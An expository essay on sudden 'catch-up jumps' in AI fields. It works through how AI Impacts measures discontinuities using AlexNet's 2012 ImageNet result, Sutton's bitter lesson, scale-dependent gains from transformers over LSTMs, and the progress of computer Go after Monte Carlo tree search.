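# Sudden catch-up when general-purpose methods reach lagging domains

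## What a catch-up jump is and how its size is measured

A catch-up jump is a burst of progress in a lagging field of artificial intelligence (AI) after a more general method enters it. Specialists in the field have usually spent years refining programs built around their own expertise, with modest gains each year. Then somebody tries a learning or search procedure that also works on quite different problems, and the best result improves at once by as much as it would normally have improved in several years. AI forecasters are interested in these jumps because, if they are common, powerful AI might arrive abruptly, without a long series of slightly weaker systems before it. One of the best-known examples comes from a 2012 image-recognition contest.

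The contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual event that began in 2010. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories ("red fox", "water bottle"), and tested the teams' programs on photographs whose labels they withheld. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto reached 16.4% with a program now known as AlexNet. The second-best team, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%.

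The two entries worked quite differently. On ImageNet's results page, the Tokyo team describes computing several kinds of image descriptor, such as SIFT and GIST, which vision researchers had designed to summarise the edges, texture, colour or layout of an image. The team turned these into long lists of numbers, trained a simple classifier on each list and took a weighted sum of the scores. The program learned mainly at the end, after people had decided which image features it would use. The Toronto team trained a convolutional neural network on raw pixel values. Each layer of the network scans the output of the layer below for patterns, and the network learned these patterns during training. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and took about a week to train on two graphics processors.

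A program like the Tokyo one is a hand-engineered system, meaning that experts in one domain wrote most of its features, rules or evaluation. A convolutional network is a general-purpose method, because the same procedure can learn quite different tasks from different examples. A record series is the sequence of best published results on a measure, here 28.2, 25.8 and 16.4. Object recognition in 2011 was a lagging domain, because its best systems did much worse than a method already known elsewhere could have done. We can say this only in hindsight, since the gap became visible only after somebody entered a large network.

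### Converting a jump into years

Whether a drop of nine points in the error rate is large depends on how fast the error had been falling before. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on the future of AI, therefore expresses such drops in years. Its researchers follow a procedure that they describe in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They take the results before the new one, decide whether these lie roughly on a straight line or on an exponential curve, and compute the average yearly progress between the first and the last of them. They then work out how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtract the years that actually went by since the last record. In symbols:

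size = (f(x₂) − f(x₁)) / r − (t₂ − t₁), where r = (f(x₁) − f(x₀)) / (t₁ − t₀)

Here x₀ is the first result in the trend, x₁ is the last record before the new one, and x₂ is the new result. Their dates are t₀, t₁ and t₂, and f is the scale on which the earlier trend looks straight. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

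Because of the subtraction, the formula gives a size of zero when a lagging field stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. People in the field would surely call the event sudden, but it only returns the record to its old trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

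### The ImageNet jump

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the method to the winning error rates from 2010, 2011 and 2012. The raw error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years (9.4 / 2.4). It took one year, so AlexNet came 2.9 years early.

But error rates rarely fall in a straight line. The group points out that going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%, so it repeats the calculation on two other scales. One is the base-2 logarithm of the error, on which every halving counts as the same amount of progress. The other is the reciprocal of the error, which is the average number of photographs per mistake.

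| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log (base 2) of the error in % | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports. So the same three error rates give a jump twice as big on one reasonable scale as on another. The logarithm and the reciprocal both put more weight on each percentage point of error when less error remains, and the reciprocal does so more strongly. They give a bigger jump because AlexNet made its gains at lower error rates than the 2011 winner had.

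The jump is less than ten years on all three scales, so the group does not count AlexNet as a substantial discontinuity. On the raw scale, however, no program could have reached ten years. A flawless program in 2012 would have removed 25.8 points of error, or 10.75 years of progress at 2.4 points a year, and subtracting one year leaves 9.75. On the other two scales, a program could have reached ten years with an error of about 9.7% (logarithm) or 13.3% (reciprocal). A jump of less than ten years is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds.

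The trend before 2012 is an even bigger problem. AI Impacts does not measure a jump at all where fewer than two earlier results exist, and ImageNet had exactly two. Any number of curves pass through two points, and the group itself calls the shape of this one "entirely ambiguous". The rate also rests on a single small difference, so that a modest error in either figure changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the best error in 2011 had been one point lower or higher:

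| 2011 error | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

Changes in the test could plausibly shift error rates by a point from one year to the next. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and the scale of the data stayed the same. But the Xerox laboratory that won in 2011 with an error of 25.8% scored 27.1% in 2012, when it entered jointly with the French institute INRIA and used a training procedure that it said had improved its validation results by about 2%. The 2012 photographs may have been harder for that kind of system, in which case part of the difference in error between years does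 not reflect progress.

AlexNet was clearly more accurate than its rivals. Russakovsky and colleagues compute 99.9% confidence intervals for the error of 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for the Tokyo entry on the same test. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports results for a network on the 2010 photographs, where that year's winner had an error of 28.2%. The conference abstract gives the network's error as 18.9%, and a later version by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 17.0%. The gap between the network and its hand-engineered rivals was therefore about ten points on either year's photographs. We can't tell from these data how many years of progress that gap represents.

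Another way to measure the jump is to estimate how long hand-engineered systems would have needed to match AlexNet on their own. Their best error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year, and AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower than that 2012 figure. At that pace, they would have needed almost ten years to catch up, or about seventeen on the reciprocal scale. This measure is closer to what "lagging" means than AI Impacts' figure is, but it depends just as heavily on a tiny amount of past progress.

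### Steps, slopes and first entries

A discontinuity in the strict sense is a step, where one advance lifts the record far above its trend. Progress can also change slope, so that each later year brings more than earlier years did, with or without a step at the start. Land speed records changed slope without a large step. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), they rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year shortly before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record came more than ten years early when measured against one line extrapolated through all the records. The investigation does find four such jumps, of 12 to 25 years, when it splits the history into several shorter trends. Superconductors had both a step and a change in slope. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and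 the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

Whether ImageNet shows a single jump or the start of a faster trend also depends on the scale. The best error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, by which time nearly every team used convolutional networks. In percentage points, 2012 stands out because the error fell by 9.4, compared with 4.7 and 5.0 in the next two years. As a share of the remaining error, the winners removed 9% in 2011, then 36%, 29% and 43%. By that measure, AlexNet's win in 2012 began a faster trend, and 2014 brought a bigger improvement than 2012. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) puts the error of the record-setting network in 2015 at about 4.5%, a further reduction of a third. The distinction matters for forecasting because the old rate of progress resumes after a single jump, while a change in slope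 makes extrapolations from the old rate wrong every year.

The formula handles slope changes indirectly. Once AlexNet is part of the record, the average rate since 2010 already includes its gain, so the 2013 winner is only about three months early on the logarithmic scale. AI Impacts tries to allow for this by starting a new trend at the third point when progress has clearly moved to a faster rate, a decision its researchers make by eye.

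The first entries on a new benchmark have no earlier trend to depart from. In 2011 ImageNet added a second task, in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Two teams took part, and the better one had an error of 42.5%. In 2012 the Toronto network had an error of 34.2%, and the best hand-engineered entry 50.0%. That margin of almost sixteen points was wider than the one in plain classification, but a single earlier result is too little to measure a jump under AI Impacts' rules. A real jump on a new benchmark can therefore be missed, and the first good score can be mistaken for a leap from nothing.

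### Ratings in games

Games have no error rate, so chess players and programmers mostly measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points about 76% and 400 points about 91%. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so Elo is already a logarithmic scale, and a steady yearly rise means that the odds against the previous year's program improve by the same factor each year. AI Impacts looked at the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years.

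Go players start at a high kyu rank and work down to 1 kyu, then move to 1 dan and count up from there. One amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game to make it even. A program that goes from 6 kyu to 1 dan has therefore gained about six stones. Stones do not convert to Elo points at a fixed rate, because strong players turn a one-stone advantage into a win more reliably than weak players do, so a trend that is linear in stones may well be curved in Elo.

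### Imported and home-grown methods

A jump of any size can come from an imported method, which has already succeeded in another domain, or from something new that people invent for the problem. Only imports count as catch-up jumps, because a field can lag behind what is known elsewhere only if something better is known there. An outsider could then, at least in principle, have noticed the gap beforehand by trying the method. No such gap exists before a home-grown invention, so a long list of these inventions would show that researchers sometimes have very good ideas, not that their fields had been lagging.

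Transatlantic flight is a clear example of an import. Ships held the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic until 1919, when a converted bomber flew over without stopping. AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but had lacked the range for the crossing.

AlexNet is a less clear case of an import. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had built convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits by the end of the 1980s, and banks used them to read cheques, so the core of the method was more than twenty years old when it reached ImageNet. But the Toronto team added a fast implementation for graphics processors and a recent technique called dropout, which keeps a network from memorising its training examples. Reading digits is also a task in computer vision. AlexNet was mostly an import if the domain is the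 recognition of objects in photographs, but if the domain is computer vision as a whole, the method was developed within it and needed more data and computing power to succeed. The number of jumps that count as imports therefore depends partly on how broadly the domains are defined, and a classification should at least include the earlier task on which the method had worked.

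## Why a domain lags and what closes the gap

For most of the years between LeCun's cheque-reading networks and AlexNet, nobody could have won a contest like ImageNet with a convolutional network. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet had much the same design as LeCun's networks of the 1990s but a thousand times as many parameters as one he described in 1998. In the early 1990s, no chip was fast enough to train a network that large, and nobody had enough labelled photographs to train it on.

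In 2006, the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use graphics processors for other calculations. Fei-Fei Li's group released the full ImageNet collection of 14 million labelled pictures in 2009. Li and a student had calculated that selecting and labelling the pictures would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two years by paying people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

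A lack of data and hardware can hold back a domain's results for decades. But the domain counts as lagging only once the better method could work there. Object recognition probably reached that point around 2009.

After that, the main obstacle was that hardly anyone was trying. A field with settled habits can neglect a method for years, even when its members know about it. Neural networks had gone out of fashion, and many researchers had switched to support vector machines, a mathematically neater way to train a classifier. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010 and fewer entered the second, but none submitted a deep network until the Toronto team did in 2012. Hinton's group had already used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network in 2009, and Hinton says he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards.

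Hand-engineered systems tend to plateau. An expert's first rules cover the common cases. Later rules cover rarer cases and have to be compatible with the existing rules, so each one takes more work and improves the system less.

These systems also gain little from faster computers. A program that computes fixed features and applies fixed rules gives the same answers sooner on a machine ten times as fast. A search program can use the extra time to look further ahead, and a neural network can be larger and train on more examples. Go programs before 2006 mostly did not play better with more computing power. Because computing gets cheaper every year, a field that relies on such programs falls further behind what is possible, even if its researchers work as well as ever.

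### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that most AI researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to get better results. But the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it usually win "by a large margin". Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation. He also thinks built-in knowledge can do lasting harm by complicating programs in ways that make them harder to scale up.

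His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

The general method won in all four of these fields, so we can't use them to estimate how often it wins. Sutton's thesis is also hard to refute because he gives no date by which the general method should win. If a hand-engineered system is still in the lead, one can always say that it hasn't been overtaken yet. The thesis doesn't imply sudden change either, and Sutton describes the shift to statistics in language processing as gradual, over decades.

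The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton himself notes, in discussing computer vision, that modern networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. One could draw the weaker conclusion that a little well-chosen knowledge beats a lot of detailed knowledge, rather than that researchers should avoid building in any.

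Other replies concern the future. Understanding AI warns against turning AlexNet's success into dogma, because its creators ignored the conventional wisdom of their day, and scaling is now the conventional wisdom. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. This need not contradict Sutton, since the research could produce another general method that uses a lot of computation.

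### A model of the delay

Sutton's thesis explains why general methods overtake hand-engineered systems, but not why the record sometimes jumps when they do. A simple model can illustrate how that happens, though it does not describe any particular field.

Suppose that the best hand-engineered system improves by e units a year, and that the level a general method could reach rises by g units a year, which is faster. At some point the general method could match the record for the first time, but nobody enters it until d years later. By then the engineered record has risen by e × d and the general method's potential by g × d, so the visible jump is

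jump = (g − e) × d units = (g/e − 1) × d years of earlier progress

With e = 1 and g = 4, the gap grows like this:

| Years since the general method could match the record | Engineered record | General method's potential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

If somebody enters the method after three years, the record jumps from 3 to 12, a gain of nine units, or nine years of progress. AI Impacts' formula gives the same answer even if the last engineered record dates from year 2. The method then gains ten units, or ten years of progress, and subtracting the one year that has passed since that record leaves nine.

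If d is zero, somebody enters the method as soon as it can match the record. The record then rises by four units a year instead of one, without a jump. From year 3 on, the record is the same in both cases. So a big jump can mean that people waited a long time to enter the method, not that the method is unusually good.

We can also use the model to estimate the delay from the ImageNet results. On the logarithmic scale, the best error fell by 0.13 a year before AlexNet and by about 0.65 a year in the two years after it, and AlexNet was 0.53 ahead of the earlier trend. Dividing 0.53 by the difference between the two rates gives a delay of about one year. Moving the 2011 error by a point changes the size of the jump by years, but shifts the estimated delay only to 0.9 or 1.1 years. The true delay was probably longer, because far fewer people worked on convolutional networks before 2012 than after,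 so the networks' potential presumably grew more slowly before then.

### Worse at small scale, better at large scale

The model treats g as a fixed number, but a method's advantage often depends on how much computation it uses. A method with strong built-in assumptions doesn't have to learn them, so it can do well with a small network and few examples. A more flexible method needs data and computation to learn the same things. With enough of both, it can also learn where the built-in assumptions are wrong. An experimenter with a small budget may therefore reject a flexible method that would perform better with a larger budget.

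Researchers have measured something similar in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Before transformers, many of these models were recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back directly at every earlier token in its context, the stretch of text it receives. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds on the same data with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers of the same size, but were worse at later tokens, where there was more text to look back on. The comparison shows how an advantage can grow with scale, although the switch to transformers was not a catch-up jump,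 because both methods are general-purpose.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured that growth. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss (prediction error) at each amount of training computation:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, and 1.9 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the loss that no model could get below. A larger A means a higher loss at every scale, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as C grows. The LSTMs had A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the transformers had A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. At the highest loss they compared, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at 2017 computing budgets the curves imply about 77 times as much.

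The two curves cross at about 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM should be better. But the fit uses only results from 10^16 operations upwards, so this crossover is a guess. Gundlach and colleagues say only that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the overall progress depends on scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers brought bigger gains at larger scale, and so did a better division of computation between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the other improvements they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and those gains did not appear to grow with scale. At a typical 2023 budget, they reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, to which the transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the better division a factor of 3.7. They calculate shares from logarithms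 because the gains multiply, which gives 72% for the transformer alone and 88% for the two changes together.

The 88% rests on a very long extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a critique from the research institute Epoch AI, objects mainly that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations while the conclusions reach to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Their total is also smaller, by a factor of 6.5, than an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023. If that missing factor had nothing to do with scale, the scale-dependent share would fall from 88% to a little over 70%.

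These results don't show that recurrent networks in general scale badly. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network, in 672 training runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models had a lower loss for the same computation across the whole range. They use less computation to relate tokens to one another, which leaves more for the rest of the network. But the research team included xLSTM's developers, and the transformer design they used for comparison dated from 2023.

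Delays matter more when a method's gains grow with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a method that saves a factor of 3 today but might save a factor of 100 if someone discovered it later and used it with more computation. A gain that large is also harder to miss. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, so researchers could hardly have overlooked transformers for long. Long delays are therefore most likely in fields where nobody runs large experiments.

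### What else changes when a new method arrives

Li says AlexNet brought together neural networks, a large dataset and graphics processors. Money and attention usually follow the first success. Any of these can improve the best result, so we can't credit a whole jump to the new method without checking the other factors.

A contest makes it easier to check the effect of data, because every team gets the same examples. The Tokyo team had the same photographs as the Toronto team and was still almost ten points behind, so the dataset alone can't explain the jump. The dataset may still have been necessary, since a large network trained on only a few thousand pictures might have done no better than the older systems. Testing this would require training both methods on the full dataset and on a small one.

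Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured separately how much better text and better training recipes improved language models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed for the same test score by a factor of 12.0, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Someone who saw only each year's best model could easily have credited the recipes with most of the progress.

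The models were small, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for larger ones. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, which fits Sutton's view. Even the 2019 recipe used a transformer, so their result is compatible with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs.

Comparing the old and new methods at several equal amounts of computation can separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. If the old method catches up when run on the new computers, the hardware explains the jump. The ImageNet contest results can't settle this, because they don't show how well the Tokyo system would have done with a week on two graphics processors.

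Money and attention mostly affect progress after the first success. Three people built AlexNet with two graphics cards, so a surge of investment can't explain its win. But by 2014 few teams were still trying to improve the hand-engineered systems, so the faster progress after 2012 partly reflects the number of people working on the new method. Counts of teams and spending would help separate this effect from that of the method itself, as would a field in which people kept working seriously on the old method.

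Whether to subtract the contribution of inputs such as computation and research effort depends on the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as these inputs grow gradually. It sets no limit on progress per calendar year. Testing this assumption requires plotting a domain's record of progress against computation and effort instead of dates, and a jump that came with a sudden hundredfold increase in computation would not count against it.

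## Computer Go: tree search in 2006 and neural networks in 2015

Computer Go improved rapidly twice, first after the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and again starting in 2015, when Google DeepMind combined tree search with deep neural networks. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Beginners and researchers also use a smaller 9 by 9 board.

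### Why classical search failed

The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on minimax search. Such a program tries every sequence of moves down to a limited depth and scores each final position with an evaluation function. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that both sides always choose their best option. A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the result.

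This approach has two problems in Go. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey by researchers who helped develop the newer methods, a player has about 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess. Looking four moves ahead without shortcuts therefore means examining 1.6 billion positions in Go, compared with 1.9 million in chess.

The second problem was that nobody could write a good evaluation function. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, the player with less territory often has a better strategic position, and the effect of a move may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes such simple counts as next to worthless in Go.

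Programmers therefore wrote expert knowledge into their programs by hand. The Many Faces of Go, a leading commercial program, ran small local searches to work out which groups could survive, and took its candidate moves from a database of patterns. A typical database held many thousands of patterns, and strong players sometimes spent years entering them. GNU Go, a free program, combined patterns with search routines for capturing and connecting stones. After thirty years of such work, the programs evaluated positions about as well as a weak amateur.

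From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Part of the reason is that, even with alpha–beta pruning at its best, searching one move deeper multiplies the computation by about the square root of the number of legal moves, which is about 14 in Go and 6 in chess. If processor speed doubles every two years, it increases eightfold in six years, enough for an extra move of lookahead in chess but not in Go. A deeper search also helps little when the evaluation function is inaccurate for the positions at the end of it.

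### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo methods replace the evaluation function with simulated games. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times, choosing moves partly or wholly at random for both sides, and counts the wins. This works in Go because a finished game is easy to score, even though an unfinished one is hard to judge. If Black wins 70% of the simulated games, Black probably has many ways to win.

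Programmers had already used random simulation in games of chance or hidden information, such as backgammon, poker and Scrabble. The first Go program to rely on it, Gobble, played at about 25 kyu, which is close to beginner level. A later program, Indigo, combined simulated games with Go patterns and won bronze medals at the Computer Go Olympiads of 2004 and 2006. In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone became the first to use the results of its simulations to grow a search tree. It repeated four steps until its time ran out:

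1. *Descent.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in its tree. At each position it picks the move with the best score, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Roll-out.* From there it plays the game to the end, using a fixed and partly random rule for both sides.
3. *Update.* It adds the result to the counts of wins and visits for every position it passed through on the way down.
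4. *Growth.* It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

Because the program returns most often to moves that have done well, the tree grows deep around promising moves and stays shallow elsewhere. In a position with 200 legal moves, the program can soon spend little time on most of them.

The choice during the descent needs some care. A program that always followed the move with the best win rate might abandon a strong move after two unlucky games. Gamblers have the same difficulty with a row of slot machines whose payouts they don't know, and statisticians had studied that problem since the 1950s. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied one of the solutions to search trees. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), gives a bonus to moves that the program has rarely tried:

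score = W / N + c × √(ln T / N)

Here N is the number of simulations in which the program tried the move, W is how many of those it won, and T is the total number of simulations from the position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and ln is the natural logarithm. Say a program has run 100 simulations from a position with three possible moves, and c is 0.5:

| Move | Wins / tries | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
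|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 / 60 | 0.550 | 0.139 | 0.689 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.500 | 0.196 | 0.696 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.400 | 0.339 | 0.739 |

The program tries C next, although C has the lowest win rate, because ten games are weak evidence. If it loses that game, C's score falls to 0.688 and the program tries B next. If c were 0.2, the program would have chosen A instead of C.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the best move if c is large enough, though this can take a very long time. In practice, it mattered more that additional simulations kept making the program stronger. This meant that Go programs could again benefit from faster computers, which had hardly helped them for several years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) collects experiments in which doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. At that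 rate, a program beats a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. Programmers could also divide the simulations among many processors, and the French program MoGo ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer.

### Putting Go knowledge back in

The basic method needs little more than the rules of the game, but the strongest programs soon added knowledge about Go. A stone often has much the same value whether a player places it now or ten moves later, so one addition, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), credits a move with the result of every simulated game in which the same player makes it at any later point. In an example from Gelly and Silver, a program has lost both simulations in which it played a certain move immediately, but has won three of the five in which it played that move later. RAVE therefore favours the move even though its ordinary win rate is zero.

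RAVE gives quick estimates that are often wrong, since an exchange of stones nearby can make a move pointless or urgent. MoGo therefore mixed the two numbers:

value = (1 − β) × win rate + β × RAVE estimate, where β = √(k / (3T + k))

With k set to 1,000, RAVE has a weight of 88% after 100 simulations from a position, 50% after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000. Gelly and Silver tested this on the small board against GNU Go, with 3,000 simulations per move and 2,300 games for each setting of k. MoGo won 24% of its games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it, a gain of 200 to 270 Elo points. Doubling computing power two or more times would give about the same gain. MoGo's developers also found that MoGo with RAVE played best when c was zero, so they dropped the exploration bonus that UCT's guarantee depends on.

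Other knowledge went into the roll-outs. MoGo first tried to rescue stones that its opponent was about to capture. If there were none to rescue, it looked for a simple pattern next to the opponent's last move, then for something to capture, and otherwise moved at random. A second version of Crazy Stone learned from human experts' games how much weight to give small patterns, and used 17,000 larger patterns to decide which moves to add to its tree.

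The new programs still contained Go knowledge, but much less of it than the old pattern databases, and they increasingly learned it from game records. Tree search is also hard to classify as imported or home-grown. Random simulation and the slot-machine formula came from outside Go, but Coulom and others combined them with a search tree while working on Go. Nobody could have noticed beforehand that Go lagged behind another game that already used the combined method. By the strict definition, the 2006 advance was therefore largely home-grown, although its method later proved general.

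### From 6 kyu to 6 dan

The new programs did not immediately overtake the old ones on the full board. On 3 September 2006, the KGS Go server, a website where people and programs play each other, held a four-round tournament. *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006) reports that GNU Go won the formal division with four wins out of four. Indigo came second, Crazy Stone fifth, and MoGo last of the seven entrants with a single win. MoGo lost to GNU Go after chasing some stones across the board in a "ladder", a capturing sequence that fails if the defender already has a stone in the right place further along. StoneCrazy, a Monte Carlo program, won the open division, which GNU Go did not enter.

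The tournament is weak evidence of the programs' exact strengths. GNU Go won its last game because its opponent had disappeared from the server, and another program was offline for about two of the four rounds. But if tree search had already been several stones better, the programs using it would hardly have finished fifth and seventh. Tree search did better on the small board, where Crazy Stone won the gold medal at the 2006 Olympiad with a rating about level with GNU Go's.

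On KGS, the strongest classical programs ranked 6 kyu, and a few years later the tree-search program Zen ranked 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 players, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* lists Zen at 3 dan in 2010. The later ranks come from *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a forum thread by yoyoma, a Go player who followed the programs' results.

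| Date | Best program | Rank on KGS | Ranks gained | Ranks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Classical programs | 6 kyu | | |
| 2010 | Zen | 3 dan | 8 | about 2 |
| June 2011 | Zen (fast games) | 5 dan | 2 | about 2 |
| March 2012 | Zen (fast games) | 6 dan | 1 | 1.3 |
| January 2016 | Zen | 7 dan | 1 | 0.3 |

The best programs gained eleven ranks between September 2006 and March 2012, or two a year. Fast games suit computers, but this makes little difference to the average. Zen's account for slower games reached 5 dan in January 2012, which still gives 1.9 ranks a year.

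Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. At that rate, the eleven ranks they gained in the five and a half years to 2012 would have taken eleven years, which put them five and a half years ahead of the trend. But her average includes this fast period. If the programs gained 30 stones in 30 years, eleven of them in the last five and a half, the earlier rate was 0.8 stones a year and the lead grows to almost nine years. The early ranks are mostly guesses by people in the field, since programs rarely played in rated tournaments before they joined KGS. Grace also looked at the Ing challenges, in which the best program each year played young trainee professionals with a handicap. The programs improved there by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not change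 over another three years.

In the first burst, the record began to rise faster but did not jump. No program came close to being ten years ahead of the previous record, and when Zen went from 5 to 6 dan in nine months, it gained only three months on the old trend. This fits the model of delay from the previous section. People entered tree search programs at about the time these could match the best engineered programs, so little unused potential had built up, and the faster rise started from roughly the existing record.

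Faster processors explain only part of the rise. If processor speed doubled every two years and each doubling added 100 Elo points, faster processors would have added about 300 points from 2006 to 2012, or little more than one of the eleven ranks. Using many processors at once added more. Grace's figures are consistent with hardware accounting for around half of long-run progress, but the faster rate after 2006 probably owed more to the algorithm and to additions such as RAVE and learned patterns.

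### AlphaGo

In March 2012, yoyoma asked other forum members when a program would reach 7 dan on KGS, and 22 of the 27 who voted expected it within two years. Zen reached it almost four years later. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar plateau from 2012 to 2015, when the best programs could beat top professionals with a handicap of four stones but lost with three. However, the British Go Association records a win for Zen with three stones in June 2013, and adds that it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games.

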